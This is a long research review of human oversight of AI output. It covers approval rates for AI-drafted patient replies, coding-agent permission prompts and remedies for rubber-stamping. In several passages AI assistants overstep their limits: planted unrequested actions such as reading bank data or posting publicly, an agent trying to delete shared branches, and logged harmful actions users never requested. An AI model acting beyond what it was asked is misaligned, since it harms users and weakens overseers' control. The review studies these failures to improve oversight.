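Approval depended strongly on the request. Only 21% of participants let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, and about a third let it read their bank transactions or delete an old timesheet. But 88% let it call the airport to confirm their flight. Excluding that call raises the refusal rate to 68%.

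Participants who approved an overreaching action may have noticed it and not minded. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, but many people would be glad to have their flight confirmed. A participant might also refuse the $25 lounge pass because it seems too expensive, without noticing that nobody had asked for it.

In one of two other groups, an AI model had already allowed eight of the necessary actions and passed the remaining ten actions, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. These participants approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions. In the other group, participants first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

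Some of those approvals contradicted what the same people had said a few minutes earlier. Before the simulated day began, Yan had described similar actions to them, said the user had not requested any of these actions, and asked for their views. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later received a prompt about the matching action, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it. These participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. But the later prompts didn't mention that nobody had asked for the action, which may have been what made it look wrong at first.

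### Why the two results differ so much

The two catch rates, about 14% and 60%, come from tests that differ in nearly every respect.

| | Anthropic | Yan, every action needing approval |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people from outside the software industry |
| Their main activity | A coding task | Supervising the assistant |
| Prompts in a session | More than 50 for some testers | 18 |
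| Planted items | 1 dangerous command | 7 overreaching actions |
| Form of the prompt | A command | A plain description |
| Planted items refused | 13.6% | 59.7% |

Fatigue from the number of prompts may have lowered the testers' refusal rate, but it can't have produced most of the gap between them and the participants in the simulated day. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in the session still refused it only 17% of the time, more than 40 points below those participants' rate.

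How easily people could see the problem probably matters more. Most people understand "Read your private messages", but they may need a command explained to them, even one an expert would call clearly dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and counts 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command without its effects. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

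The participants' main task may matter just as much. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant", and those who had to approve everything spent about eight seconds on each request. The testers had come to do a coding task, and each prompt interrupted it. People who are interrupted can understand a warning and still dismiss it to get back to their task.

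Bad requests were also far more common in the simulated day, which could have kept people alert, but Yan's comparison gives this idea little support. Overreaching actions made up 39% of the prompts for people who were asked to approve every action and 70% for those who had help from the AI model, yet the second group refused slightly fewer of them. Both shares are very high, though. By the time a single bad command appears in a long session, people who have seen only harmless requests may have stopped expecting one.

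Incentives are harder to assess. Neither group had real money or files at risk. Refusing had no consequences in the simulated day, because the script continued either way, while a tester who refused a command might have delayed the work they were there to finish. Programmers face that pressure at work too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, and that people also consider whether they could undo the action. A tester in a throwaway environment might have thought they could undo anything.

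The form of the prompt and the competing task seem the most likely main causes, but neither experiment varied them, so this is an outside reader's judgment. A simple test would be to show plain descriptions to half of the testers in a coding session.

### Which errors get through

Approvers are best at catching errors that are visible and out of place, such as a failed check or a request to read private messages. They do badly when the faulty item looks like a good one and the fault appears only under a particular condition, as with the duplicate in a list or the two back-to-back classes. But even visible errors get through when people aren't looking, and most testers approved the dangerous commands that were supposed to be obvious.

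Reviewers can also miss an error when the process behind it looks sensible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use an agent that browses the web. They chose tasks on which the agent sometimes failed, rather than planting errors. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Another participant read in the agent's log that three items had been added to a food order and believed it, though the basket held only two. In a follow-up study, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

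Some of this should apply to prose. An email with a wrong figure in a fluent sentence resembles faulty code that passes its checks, and the beginners who left a 45-degree turn in an audio description made a similar mistake. But the programmers could run the code, which was one of their main advantages. The nearest equivalent for an email is to check its deadline against the project plan, and nothing in the draft shows that this is necessary.

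But an office worker often knows the facts already, and some errors in text are easy to spot. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that having a person check notes produced by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is far better than any result from the code experiments. Misheard words may be unusually easy to catch, since they often turn a sentence into nonsense. An AI system that writes fluent prose makes fewer such mistakes, so its errors may be harder to see.

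The same review warns that omissions are difficult to identify, and software has this problem too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. AI reviewers may fail for different reasons from people, but the result is similar to that of the mammogram readers who missed cancers the software had not marked. It suggests that a test for email should delete information from drafts as well as insert errors.

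The unrequested offer is a harder case. The drafted refusal of the client proposal included a promise to mentor a colleague, which nobody had asked for. The promise was in plain view, sounded helpful, and contradicted nothing the employee knew. The closest match in the simulated day is the call to the airport, which 30 of 34 people approved.

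## Records from systems in use

Logs from software in daily use come from real work, with real patients or files, unlike most of the experiments. A hospital's message system can store the AI's draft, the reply the clinician sent and the time of each click. Researchers can use these records to work out how often clinicians use drafts, how much they edit them and how long they take. But the log doesn't contain a correct answer to compare the reply with, so it can't show whether an approved draft was right.

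Hospital inboxes are the best-recorded case of people sending AI-written drafts. Most of the hospitals studied use health record software from Epic, which shows the draft next to the patient's message and offers two buttons, "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply". A clinician who chooses the draft can edit any part of it.

### How often clinicians start from the draft

One of the first trials took place at Stanford in the summer of 2023. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 doctors, nurses and pharmacists for five weeks while GPT-4 drafted replies. When a draft was available, the average clinician started from it 20% of the time. In primary care clinics, pharmacists did so 44% of the time and nurses 11%.

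That average gives someone who answered three messages as much weight as someone who answered 300. When all the available drafts are pooled, the clinicians started from about 14% of them (an average of 8.6 out of 59.4 each). Even this figure may overstate how much they relied on the drafts, because Garcia and colleagues counted a draft as used if the clinician clicked "Start with Draft", even if they then deleted every word.

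Later studies found similar rates. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) examined the logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of drafts overall, and the rate rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved its instructions to the model. *Poetic or Prosaic?* examined 30 primary care doctors over almost the same months. The doctors used 2,264 of the 21,073 drafts they saw, or 11%, and their use declined over time.

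*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes another hospital where clinicians used 12% of drafts. At a third hospital, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but 17 nurses had joined the original 27 doctors by then, so the doctors may not have changed their habits much.

The highest rate of draft use was at a Dutch hospital, where clinicians started from the AI draft in 58% of replies. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians in 14 specialties at the University Medical Center in Groningen. Use varied widely between specialties.

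At most of these hospitals, clinicians left at least four-fifths of the drafts unused, which is evidence against the idea that people simply approve whatever an AI system gives them. But the records are from 2023 and 2024, when GPT-4 or similar models wrote the drafts. Clinicians might use more of the drafts that current models write, and they would have good reason to if those drafts are better.

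### What declining a draft means

A clinician who doesn't use a draft hasn't necessarily judged it. The New York system produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply, so the 19.4% is presumably a share of replies. If so, about four in every hundred drafts became the start of a message to a patient. In *Poetic or Prosaic?*, doctors used 3.4% of the 66,200 drafts the software generated. Many of the unused drafts may have been good answers to messages that didn't need a reply.

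The logs also don't show whether clinicians read the drafts they left unused. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the New York researchers as saying this is difficult to determine with certainty. They estimate that reading the draft as well as the patient's message would add 135% to the time spent on each message. A busy clinician therefore has a strong reason to ignore the draft without judging its quality.

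Declining a draft also takes clinicians very little extra time. In Groningen, the median time from opening a message to sending the reply was 157 seconds for replies started from blank and 153 seconds for those that kept a substantial part of the draft. Clinicians who kept the draft spent less time writing (74 seconds compared with 88) but more time reading before they began (53 seconds compared with 34). The typical reply written from blank was 34 words long, so a draft couldn't save much typing.

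The New York logs show a somewhat larger time saving. The median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But the clinicians chose which drafts to use, and if they used them mostly for simple questions, those replies would have been quicker anyway.

Research from Dartmouth suggests another reason why clinicians decline so many drafts. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected about 146,000 patient messages and the replies clinicians wrote. They used about 144,000 of these conversations to train models and built their tests from the rest. They generated the drafts themselves and estimated how much a clinician would have had to add and delete to turn each one into the reply they wanted. According to the paper,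 the hospital network does not allow the researchers' models to be used for live messages, although Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* presents the work as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies.

The best model's drafts would have reduced clinicians' editing by about 26% on a test set of 100 partly synthetic messages. Using one clinician's reply as another clinician's draft would have reduced editing by 24% on 40 of those messages. Clinicians might therefore decline most drafts even if a colleague had written them.

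The AI drafts also differed consistently from clinicians' replies. Models without special training or instructions gave a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. They asked about symptoms in only 2% of drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug was worried about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require some adjustment in diet, while the doctor asked whether she might be pregnant.

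A clinician checking the draft could easily overlook the missing question, as with the omissions in the earlier experiments. Clinicians who ignore most drafts avoid this problem.

### What happens to the drafts that clinicians use

Clinicians in Groningen started 529 replies from a draft, but 302 of these ended up with less than a 10% match to it, by the researchers' main measure. The other 227 made up about a quarter of all 919 replies, and the median reply among them kept 86% of the draft's wording.

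Some of the clinicians who sent the 302 replies may have kept a good deal of the draft. The paper's other similarity score gives these replies a median overlap of 58% with the draft, far above the 16% for replies started from blank. The two scores also disagree on the 227 replies with more of the draft, where the stricter score is only 51%. Editing clearly varied a great deal, but the scores don't establish that clinicians threw away exactly 302 drafts.

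Few clinicians send a draft unchanged. In one deployment that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with minimal or no edits. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 35 studies of AI-drafted replies in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* and concluded that drafts in live use almost always needed editing. In Groningen, the software required clinicians to open a draft for review before sending it.

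In one exchange from Groningen, a doctor overruled the draft reply to a patient recovering from norovirus, who had asked when to send in a stool sample. According to the draft, the patient should wait until the virus could no longer be in the stool, which could take up to three weeks. The doctor told the patient to wait four weeks, explained what would happen if the result was high, and added some sympathy about the stomach flu. The doctor kept little of the draft except the fact about three weeks.

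*Poetic or Prosaic?* reports an average overlap of 0.60 between the drafts doctors used and the messages they sent, on a scale where 1 means identical wording in the same order. Like the high retention in the experiments, this overlap could arise because doctors choose drafts that already match what they were going to write, or because the drafts change what they send. The Dartmouth finding that clinicians' own replies have little in common makes the second explanation more plausible, except for messages with an obvious answer.

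A hospital could tell these explanations apart by hiding the draft for a random selection of messages and comparing the replies written with and without one. A log of chosen drafts isn't enough to do this. A study in San Diego came fairly close to such an experiment by randomly deciding when each doctor got access to drafts.

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, recruited 52 doctors in 2023. Half got AI-written drafts immediately and the others three weeks later, and another 70 doctors who hadn't volunteered were the comparison group. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased doctors' reading time before replying by 21.8% and the length of their replies by 17.9%, but did not clearly change the time they spent writing.

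The increase in length is an average over all replies, including those for which the doctor ignored the draft, so the effect on replies that used one must have been larger. Suppose that doctors used drafts for one reply in five, as at Stanford, and that their other replies stayed the same length. Then:

change in length when a draft is used = 1.179⁵ ≈ 2.3

The fifth power comes from the study's use of proportional changes. On these assumptions, using a draft made the typical reply more than twice as long. This is direct evidence from real work that drafts change what doctors send, and the increase can't be due to doctors choosing drafts already close to their own style. We can't tell from this result whether the extra text was good for patients.

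For doctors who got the drafts immediately, median reading time rose by only five seconds, from 26 to 31. One draft that Tai-Seale and colleagues reproduce is 103 words long and would take about 25 seconds to read at a normal speed, so many doctors probably skimmed the draft or skipped it before deciding how to reply. However, some messages had no draft, and if a doctor clicked "Start with Draft" and then read the draft carefully, that time was counted as writing time.

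The San Diego researchers also published some drafts next to the replies that doctors sent. One draft answered a patient who had written about a prescription that was helping with weight loss. The pharmacy had a 1.75 mg dose available, and the draft offered to prescribe it but recommended an appointment first. The doctor removed the offer, explained that the dose was fairly high and could not be split, and asked what the patient thought about the risk of side effects. The draft also promised to check whether the patient needed more tests. The doctor checked before replying and wrote that the patient probably needed none before the appointment.

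The doctor kept almost all of the draft's pleasantries, from the greeting about the Fourth of July to the good wishes for a trip to Thailand, but used independent judgment on the medicine, which seems sensible. The researchers chose this example, so it can't show how often other doctors were as careful.

By default, each reply ended with a footer stating that part of the message was generated automatically and "was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor. One of the published drafts already contains this footer, naming an Epic employee, although nobody had yet reviewed or edited the text. The software therefore adds the same assurance whether the doctor has rewritten the reply or barely read it. The footer was meant to provide transparency, and patients do learn from it that AI was involved, but it is no better evidence of a review than the click on "send".

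### Whether the approved text was right

Edit logs are a poor guide to whether approvers catch errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied software at the University of California, Davis that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 of 960 notes unedited. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

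The 31 doctors in the pilot also rated 356 drafts for errors. They found 19 (5.3%) with a mistake that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft included an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. The share of words a doctor changes, be it 1.9% or 69%, doesn't show whether the doctor catches errors like this one.

Doctors edited 85% of the notes for which editing data were available, but reported a problem in only 32% of the drafts they rated. Although the samples were different, the gap suggests that many edits were not made to fix errors. The 5.3% figure for serious mistakes may be too low, because doctors rated the notes from their own consultations and could not report mistakes they failed to notice.

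For *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues assembled nearly 147,000 patient messages from Stanford, each with its AI draft and the clinician's reply. An independent physician reviewed 100 of the drafts and found at least one error in 57, nearly always in the clinical reasoning. The error rate across all drafts is probably lower, because the researchers drew half of the sample from drafts that an automated checker had flagged.

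The physician judged the drafts, not the replies that patients received, so the 57% doesn't measure failed approvals either. But Stanford has the text needed to measure them. Researchers could take the faulty drafts that clinicians chose to start from and check whether each error remained in the reply. They would have to exclude replies started from blank, because a clinician who never read the draft would appear to have caught its mistakes.

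That calculation would be a useful check on the simulated inbox described by Medical Economics, in which each of four faulty drafts was sent unedited by 35% to 45% of the 20 doctors. Doctors who can ignore drafts they don't trust might do better, or they might do worse because they choose the drafts that look right.

### Permission prompts and plans

Approvals in the logs of coding agents look much more like rubber-stamping. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's announcement making automatic checks the default. An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

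The contrast with hospitals comes partly from what happens when the person declines. A clinician who ignores a draft can write 34 words and finish about as quickly as they would have with the draft. A programmer who refuses a command stops the work until the agent finds another way, and they may not know a better command. Clinicians are also choosing whether to start from the draft, so they might decline an acceptable one, whereas a programmer answering a permission prompt decides only whether the action may go ahead.

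The 97% also excludes actions that never produced a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were very broad: 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose program such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. Someone might write such a rule because the agent keeps asking to run the same harmless test, but the rule would also allow a Python script that deletes the project.

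Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

A standing permission can be sensible, for example when it covers only a tool that formats code. But the user grants it before the agent proposes the actions it covers, so the user can't have assessed any of them. People who turn off the prompts this way don't count toward the approval rate, so the 97% probably comes disproportionately from people who still want the agent to ask.

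The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for their approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise some requests more than others.

A plan describes in ordinary language what the user wanted done. A programmer can compare it with the task they had in mind, even if they would struggle to work out what a long command does. This fits the planted-error tests, in which people refused overreaching requests in plain language far more often than dangerous commands. A plan also usually comes before the work begins, when changing direction is still easy. And one plan can cover a task that later produces dozens of permission prompts, so people are less likely to tire of reading plans.

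But the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands were unsuitable, a perfect reviewer would produce the same figures. Plans probably are unsuitable more often, since there are many reasonable ways to build something and the user may want a different one. Some users may also reject a plan because reading it gave them a better idea, which is a sign of authorship even if the plan contained no mistake.

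Approving a plan can also make it reasonable to think less about the commands that carry it out, such as those that move files after a programmer has agreed to reorganise them. The danger is that a command goes beyond the plan. In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A plan to "clean up old branches" would have looked fine, and the user could have learned only from the command that the agent was about to delete shared branches.

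### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Anthropic argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users are clicking "approve" by reflex. They may be, but careful reviewers could have the same rate.

Suppose that 2% of drafts are bad. One reviewer refuses every bad draft and also refuses 1% of the good ones by mistake. Another reads nothing and refuses 3% at random. For 10,000 drafts, the expected results are:

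| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts refused, out of 200 | 200 | 6 |
| Good drafts refused, out of 9,800 | 98 | 294 |
| Approval rate | 97.02% | 97.00% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 3% |
| Bad drafts sent | 0 | 194 |

The approval rates differ by only two drafts in 10,000. The reason is clear from how refusals add up:

refusal rate = (share bad × catch rate) + (share good × share of good drafts refused)

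If 2% of drafts are bad and a reviewer refuses 3% of all drafts, the reviewer could be catching anywhere from none to all of the bad ones. The reviewer would be refusing about 3% of the good drafts in the first case and about 1% in the second.

The refusal rate does set a limit when bad drafts are common:

highest possible catch rate = refusal rate ÷ share of drafts that are bad

If 10% of drafts are bad, a reviewer who refuses 3% of all drafts catches at most 30% of the bad ones. Claude Code's 3% refusal rate would prove that users miss at least half of the bad commands only if at least 6% of commands were bad. Anthropic believes that most prompts are for safe, routine commands and gives no figure for the rest. Its experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of poor reviewing.

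A company could learn much more from its own logs by checking a random sample of what people approved. In the example, 2% of the drafts approved by the random reviewer are bad, and none of those approved by the careful reviewer are. A sample of 150 drafts approved by the random reviewer has about a 95% chance of including at least one bad draft (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Checking 150 drafts takes an afternoon if they are short emails, but the checker has to be able to recognise a bad one.

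Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in real coding sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and Anthropic's safety system had already flagged each session. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% for sessions in which an automatic check had replaced manual approval.

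People had therefore approved at least some very harmful actions in real work as well as in a test environment. The comparison between the two kinds of session is less convincing, because users chose which one to run. Anthropic recommends reviewing actions personally for high-stakes changes to live systems. If programmers follow that advice, sessions with manual approval could contain more serious harm even if the programmers are good reviewers. The figures also count only the harmful actions that went ahead, so Anthropic would have to add the ones users refused to calculate a catch rate.

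## Experiments on improving the review

Telling approvers to be careful is probably not enough, since warnings about a biased assistant made no difference in the opinion experiments. Researchers have instead tried changing the order of the work, the effort required of the approver, the look of the draft, and the timing and display of the approval request. A good remedy should help approvers catch more problems without making them reject more good drafts, but few of the experiments measured both effects.

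### Judging before seeing the draft

An approver can decide what a reply should say, or at least note its key points, before reading the draft, and then compare the draft with a judgment it did not influence. In principle this should help most with omissions, because an approver who has written "needs to come in" can check whether the draft includes it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested the effect of showing doctors an AI's analysis before or after they gave their own. Seventy doctors in the United States each had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. A version of GPT-4 with special instructions analysed each case, compared its conclusions with the doctor's and commented on any disagreements. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered with the help of ordinary resources such as Google,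 then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

| Way of working | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, but that appears to be the median (89.5%), while the other figures are averages. The 75% comes from the first answers of the same doctors who reached 82% after revising them.

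Doctors who made their own judgment first therefore did no better than those who saw the AI's analysis first, and they may have done slightly worse. The three-point gap could easily be chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% higher. That result is less likely to be chance, although it was one of several secondary comparisons.

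A likely reason is that the AI was better at these cases than the doctors, so moving toward its answers raised their scores. Unaided doctors scored 75% and the AI scored 87%. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, closing about 83% of that gap, while those who judged first scored 82%, closing about 58%. These shares are only a rough sign of influence, because two people can get the same score with different answers. But they fit the idea that judging first makes people more independent, which lowers their scores when the adviser is better than they are. If the AI had scored 60%, the same independence might have raised the doctors' scores.

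The AI's own analysis also became less independent. Doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them and in 3% when it had not. Many doctors who wanted a second opinion therefore got their own diagnoses back. A hospital could avoid this by sending the AI only the case at first and adding the doctor's answers later.

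The same problem can arise with email. If an employee types their key points into the drafting tool, the draft will probably follow them, so the message is more likely to match what the employee meant. But if one of those points is a wrong deadline, the draft will repeat it. To get a second check on the facts, the employee would have to withhold those points from the tool until it had written its own draft.

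People who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice can still be influenced by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 study, pathology experts gave their own assessment and then saw the AI's advice. Their final answers gave only slightly more weight to their own assessment than to the advice, and they moved toward the advice whether doing so made their answers better or worse. In the kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors also answered first, and bad advice did very little harm. But no group saw the AI's answer first, so the trial can't show that the order protected the doctors.

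Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's analysis, so their trial didn't measure how often doctors catch them. But one group of doctors judged the cases before seeing the analysis. After they saw it, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The researchers could count those 12 only because they had a record of the first answers. A hospital that kept such a record could find the cases where AI made its doctors' answers worse, which it can't do from approved drafts alone.

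Doctors who judged first took slightly longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 for the others, but this difference could also be due to chance. The extra time would be proportionately greater for short emails, because someone who notes the key points of a 34-word reply has nearly written it.

### Making acceptance take more effort

A cognitive forcing function is a step that pushes people to think before they can continue, such as a checklist or an enforced pause. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on advice from AI. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right about the ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw each suggestion immediately. Others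 had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw it.

When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27% if they went through a forcing step, and 49% if they had no AI. The forcing steps undid a little less than half of the harm from bad suggestions. The three steps did not differ significantly, so answering first was not clearly better than waiting half a minute.

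Accuracy across all questions was almost the same with a forcing step (57%) as without one (56%). Participants did better with a forcing step on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse on the rest. The averages imply that accuracy on the rest was about 67% with a forcing step and 72% without. That trade-off might be acceptable if the approver's job is to stop the AI's mistakes.

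Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its approval screen by user satisfaction could end up with a bad one. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the forcing steps clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, their share of correct answers rose from 2% to 11%, while everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%.

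*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested a forcing step on something much closer to an AI-written draft. University students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and four contained planted flaws: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty interpretation of results and an unsuitable structure. In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and another 64 also had to write a brief reason each time.

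| | Click only | Click and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Discrimination | 0.16 | 0.45 |

Writing reasons raised the catch rate from 35% to 59%, and students accepted no fewer of the sound suggestions. This is the best result of any remedy discussed here.

Requiring students to click on each suggestion separately made almost no difference. In a third group, students could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did. Of those who had to click on each one, 31% still accepted all eight, compared with 16% of those who had to give reasons. Every student also saw a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes. These results suggest that confirmation boxes like the one in the email experiment are unlikely to help much.

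Many of the reasons were superficial. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "stronger evidence" and "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the comment "Not really necessary". Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory questioned whether it was true. Another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it. They were right to reject it, but the same reasoning would not have ruled out an invented theory that supported their argument.

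Tao and colleagues can't say exactly why the requirement worked. Having to give reasons may have made students think, slowed them down, or hinted that some suggestions were bad. But a general hint would probably have made students reject more sound suggestions too, and they didn't. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current AI model would normally produce, so the comparison between the groups is more informative than the acceptance rates.

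The main drawback of written reasons is the extra time they take. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for the eight decisions was 297 seconds with written reasons and 121 without, or about 22 more seconds per suggestion. If each email needed one reason, an employee who approved 50 a day would spend an extra 18 minutes on them.

What the approver has to write about may also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to say what the AI had assumed at some step of its plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group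 did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without adding to participants' mental load. Asking both questions may have been no better, or even harmful. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, so their impressions were a poor guide to which question worked better. It makes sense that asking about assumptions would work better for a text like the refused client proposal, where an employee who asks what the draft assumes about their free time should notice the offer to mentor a colleague.

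### Changing how the draft looks

AI can make a weak proposal look finished. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, tested whether this polish makes flaws harder to see. The company ran the study itself and gives fewer details than an academic paper would. It asked 903 knowledge workers to review a colleague's proposal for reducing the number of requests to the IT department. The proposal was to build a self-help site, and it had two basic flaws. It included no plan for getting employees to use the site, and its measure of success was visits to the site, not a fall in requests.

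Reviewers who saw an AI-polished version were 22% less likely to flag one flaw and 15% less likely to flag the other than those who saw rough notes. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback. These are relative changes, and Atlassian doesn't give the underlying rates, so a fall of 22% could mean a drop from 50% to 39%, or from 10% to about 8%.

The reviewers spent 62% longer on the polished version and read it 31% more slowly, so they weren't skimming, yet they found fewer flaws in it. A manager therefore can't tell that a draft was checked well from seeing that the approver spent two minutes on it.

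Atlassian proposed marking the polished draft "Early Draft" and explicitly asking for feedback. The share of reviewers who considered the draft highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%, and reviewers' willingness to criticise returned to the level for rough notes. Atlassian says the label almost entirely removes the effect of AI polish, but it doesn't separately report how many flaws reviewers found when the draft was labelled. Reviewers who feel freer to criticise may find more flaws, or they may just write more comments. The request for feedback, rather than the label, could also have caused most of the change.

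The label is easy to add, but it might not work for long on AI-written drafts. In the study, each reviewer saw one proposal and learned something about it from the label. If an email program put "Early Draft" on every message, users would soon learn nothing from it. According to Atlassian, managers and people over 45 spotted the flaws about equally well whether or not the proposal was polished, so the label may also matter less for experienced approvers.

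Information shown next to a draft can change how much of it people use. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people who saw an overview of the AI assistant's values relied on the assistant 20% less on average and wrote more distinctive text. This did not happen when the overview compared the assistant's values with their own. People can also use less of a draft without finding its errors.

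### Choosing when to ask

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to plan a trip or fill a shopping basket. If it asks for approval only at the end, an early mistake can spoil every later step, but if it asks at every step, the user might as well do the job alone. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that chooses when the user should check the agent's work to minimise the total time.

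The model is based on how eight people dealt with agents' mistakes in a preliminary study. They looked at the result and, if it seemed wrong, went back through the steps to find the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the work from there. The expected time for a possible next check is:

expected time = time to check + (chance of no error × time for the rest) + sum over each step of [chance that the first error is there × (time to find, correct and redo + time for the rest)]

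The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks that gives the lowest expected time. Suppose a task has 16 steps of ten seconds each, and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the user finds it at the end, the agent redoes 15 steps in 150 seconds. If the user checks after step 4, the agent redoes three steps in 30 seconds. But if the mistake comes at step 15, an early check only wastes time.

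Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking video game. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. They saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the scheduled checks, and 81% agreed that the checks reduced errors.

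The 81% figure measures opinion, and the study did not report a catch rate. The model is built on the assumption that anyone who looks at a faulty result will recognise it. Once the user has approved a step, the model treats all earlier steps as correct and never sends the user back to them. In the preliminary study, people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials, so this assumption is too optimistic even when people are paying attention. Participants in the main study had good reason to pay attention, since six of each person's seven trials contained an error.

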